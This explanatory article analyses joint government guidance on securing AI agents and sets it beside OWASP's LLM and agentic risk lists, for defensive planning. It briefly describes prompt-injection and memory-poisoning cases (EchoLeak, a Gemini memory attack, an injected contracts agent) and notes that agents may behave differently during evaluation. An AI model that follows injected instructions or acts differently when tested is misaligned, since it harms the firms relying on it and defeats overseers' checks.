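The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They warn that misuse of agents can disrupt services, breach privacy and cause security incidents. They advise against ever giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and say organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The agencies also say reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because test results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and reflect real conditions only in part. Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation. Security tools for agents have gaps, and rules designed for human staff don't always work for software.

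The agencies also want organisations to consider whether a task needs an agent at all. If the lawyers want a reminder 60 days before each contract expires, an ordinary database query can produce it, and a supplier can't manipulate that query through prompt injection.

An obvious objection to this rule is that many organisations have already broken it, and it doesn't help them make their existing agents safer. The agencies write in their own introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 includes oversight measures for higher-risk uses, so at least one of the six agencies expects such uses. According to a figure Sotiropoulos cites, 70% of senior executives put innovation ahead of security.

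Widespread use isn't evidence of safety, though. For organisations that go beyond the rule, the agencies recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and approval by a person as well when the stakes are high. Their conclusion is also less strict than their introduction. It advises organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which implies that harder tasks may follow. The most workable reading is that low-risk use is the default and anything else needs a justification. But the agencies don't spell this out, so an auditor and a project manager could cite different parts of the guidance to support opposite decisions.

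A more serious weakness is that the agencies never define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". Even NIST's calendar copilot could handle sensitive information, since a calendar can reveal that the directors meet a competitor every Thursday. The read-only contracts assistant would fail the "non-sensitive" test because it handles confidential text, even though it can't edit it. Taken literally, the rule would exclude almost any agent that reads a mailbox.

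The risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task, and the agencies acknowledge that privileges directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. A firm can make some tasks low-risk by limiting what the agent can access. For example, a scheduling agent that can see only when people are free has no access to meeting details, such as the name of a competitor.

David C's principle is that an injected system can do whatever an attacker with its tools could do. A firm can apply this by asking what an attacker would achieve by controlling the agent for as long as the firm would take to notice. If the agent edits copies of public tender documents, restoring the old versions might take an afternoon, but if it sends contracts, the firm might end up with a bad deal with every supplier on the list.

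### A hundred practices in no particular order

The agencies recommend just over 100 practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, including 14 for monitoring and auditing. An appendix adds 18 prerequisites. The agencies don't rank their recommendations, so limiting an agent's privileges, which any firm can start doing today, appears in the same list as a scoring system for agents' reputations. They also recommend using interpretability tools to observe the reasoning behind an agent's decisions, which depends on research that is far from finished.

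Labels at the start of each stage show which practices matter most to developers, vendors and operators. They help a firm that buys its agents, because it can leave most design and development work to the supplier, though it still has 60 practices for deployment and operation.

The long list also fits poorly with the advice on low-risk tasks. An agent that only looks up free times in a calendar shouldn't be making privileged calls, so it hardly needs fresh cryptographic proof before each one. Much of the list would be useful mainly to organisations that use agents for riskier tasks than the advice allows.

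The agencies write for governments and critical infrastructure as well as ordinary companies, so no single ranking would suit both a power grid and a law office. They do call governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites", but those four headings cover a large part of the document.

CyberSaint, a security vendor, points out in *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* that a ranked list of risks shows what can go wrong but not what to pay for first. The company suggests estimating the financial loss from each risk. That is sensible in principle, but with so few recorded incidents, most of the estimates would be guesses.

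It is easier to begin with the cheapest controls that still work after an attacker has deceived the model. For the contracts agent, the firm would first withhold the ability to send, then limit the agent's access to the contract it is working on, and then keep every earlier version. The firm can do all three without buying a new product. If it later allows sending, it would next add an approval screen that compares the old and new clauses. Injection filters are worth adding, but they only make successful attacks less frequent. Logging should start on the first day, because the firm can't use a log to reconstruct edits made before logging began.

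### Chat tools with connectors and memory

All of this assumes that a firm knows which of its tools are agents. CyberSaint says the LLM list is enough for a system that only generates text, and that both lists apply once the system can call a tool. But an assistant that searches the firm's files is calling a tool, so by this rule nearly every office assistant would need both lists.

OWASP's examples don't strictly separate agents from chat tools. EchoLeak illustrates the first entry on the agent list, although Copilot was working as a chat tool. Sotiropoulos also describes a variant in which Copilot replies to an email with earlier attachments. Sending that reply would make Copilot an agent, but the attack that the Aim Labs researchers demonstrated didn't require this ability.

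Memory causes a similar problem. In the Gemini attack on the agent list, an attacker plants false information in the assistant's long-term memory, which affects its answers weeks later. The attack works even if the assistant can't take actions. CyberSaint describes LLM risks as bounded by the session, but that is true only of tools that keep no memory between sessions. According to Invicti, the 2026 LLM list also covers injected text that persists in memory.

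Sotiropoulos places AI systems on a scale instead of drawing a line between chat tools and agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is at the bottom, with risks "limited to manipulation and data leaks", and he singles out three entries from the agent list for it: goal hijack, memory poisoning and trust exploitation. Networks of agents belonging to different organisations are at the top. He rates Copilot "low", but that describes how complex the risk is, and a simple data leak can still be very damaging.

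A firm can record what each system can read and change, which tools it can call and whether it keeps a memory, regardless of whether it is labelled a chat tool or an agent. CyberSaint recommends a similar inventory. The entry for the contracts assistant might start as "reads contracts, changes nothing, searches the contract store, no memory". If the supplier adds a memory in March and a "share" button in June, the firm updates the entry and checks the new functions before the lawyers use them. If the firm had recorded the product only as a "chat tool", it would have had no reason to review it again.

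### Agents that staff install themselves

The joint guidance has no passage on agents that employees install without permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote it for developers, vendors and operators, and assume that the organisation has decided to use the agent. Their closest advice is to keep the trusted registry of agents described earlier.

A registry works against an unknown agent that presents its own key, but it does little against an agent on a lawyer's laptop that uses her login, because the firm's systems treat its requests as hers. In OWASP's announcement of its agent list, Keren Katz, who co-led the list and works for the security company Tenable, said that companies are often exposed to attacks on agents "without realizing that agents are running in their environments".

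The advice on low-risk tasks doesn't help here either, because a firm can't assess a task it doesn't know about. It first has to find the agent, using the app permission checks and staff surveys recommended for shadow AI, but these may miss an agent that runs entirely under the lawyer's own account. If such an agent emails a supplier an amended contract, the supplier sees an ordinary email from the lawyer, and the firm's mail log also shows her as the sender.
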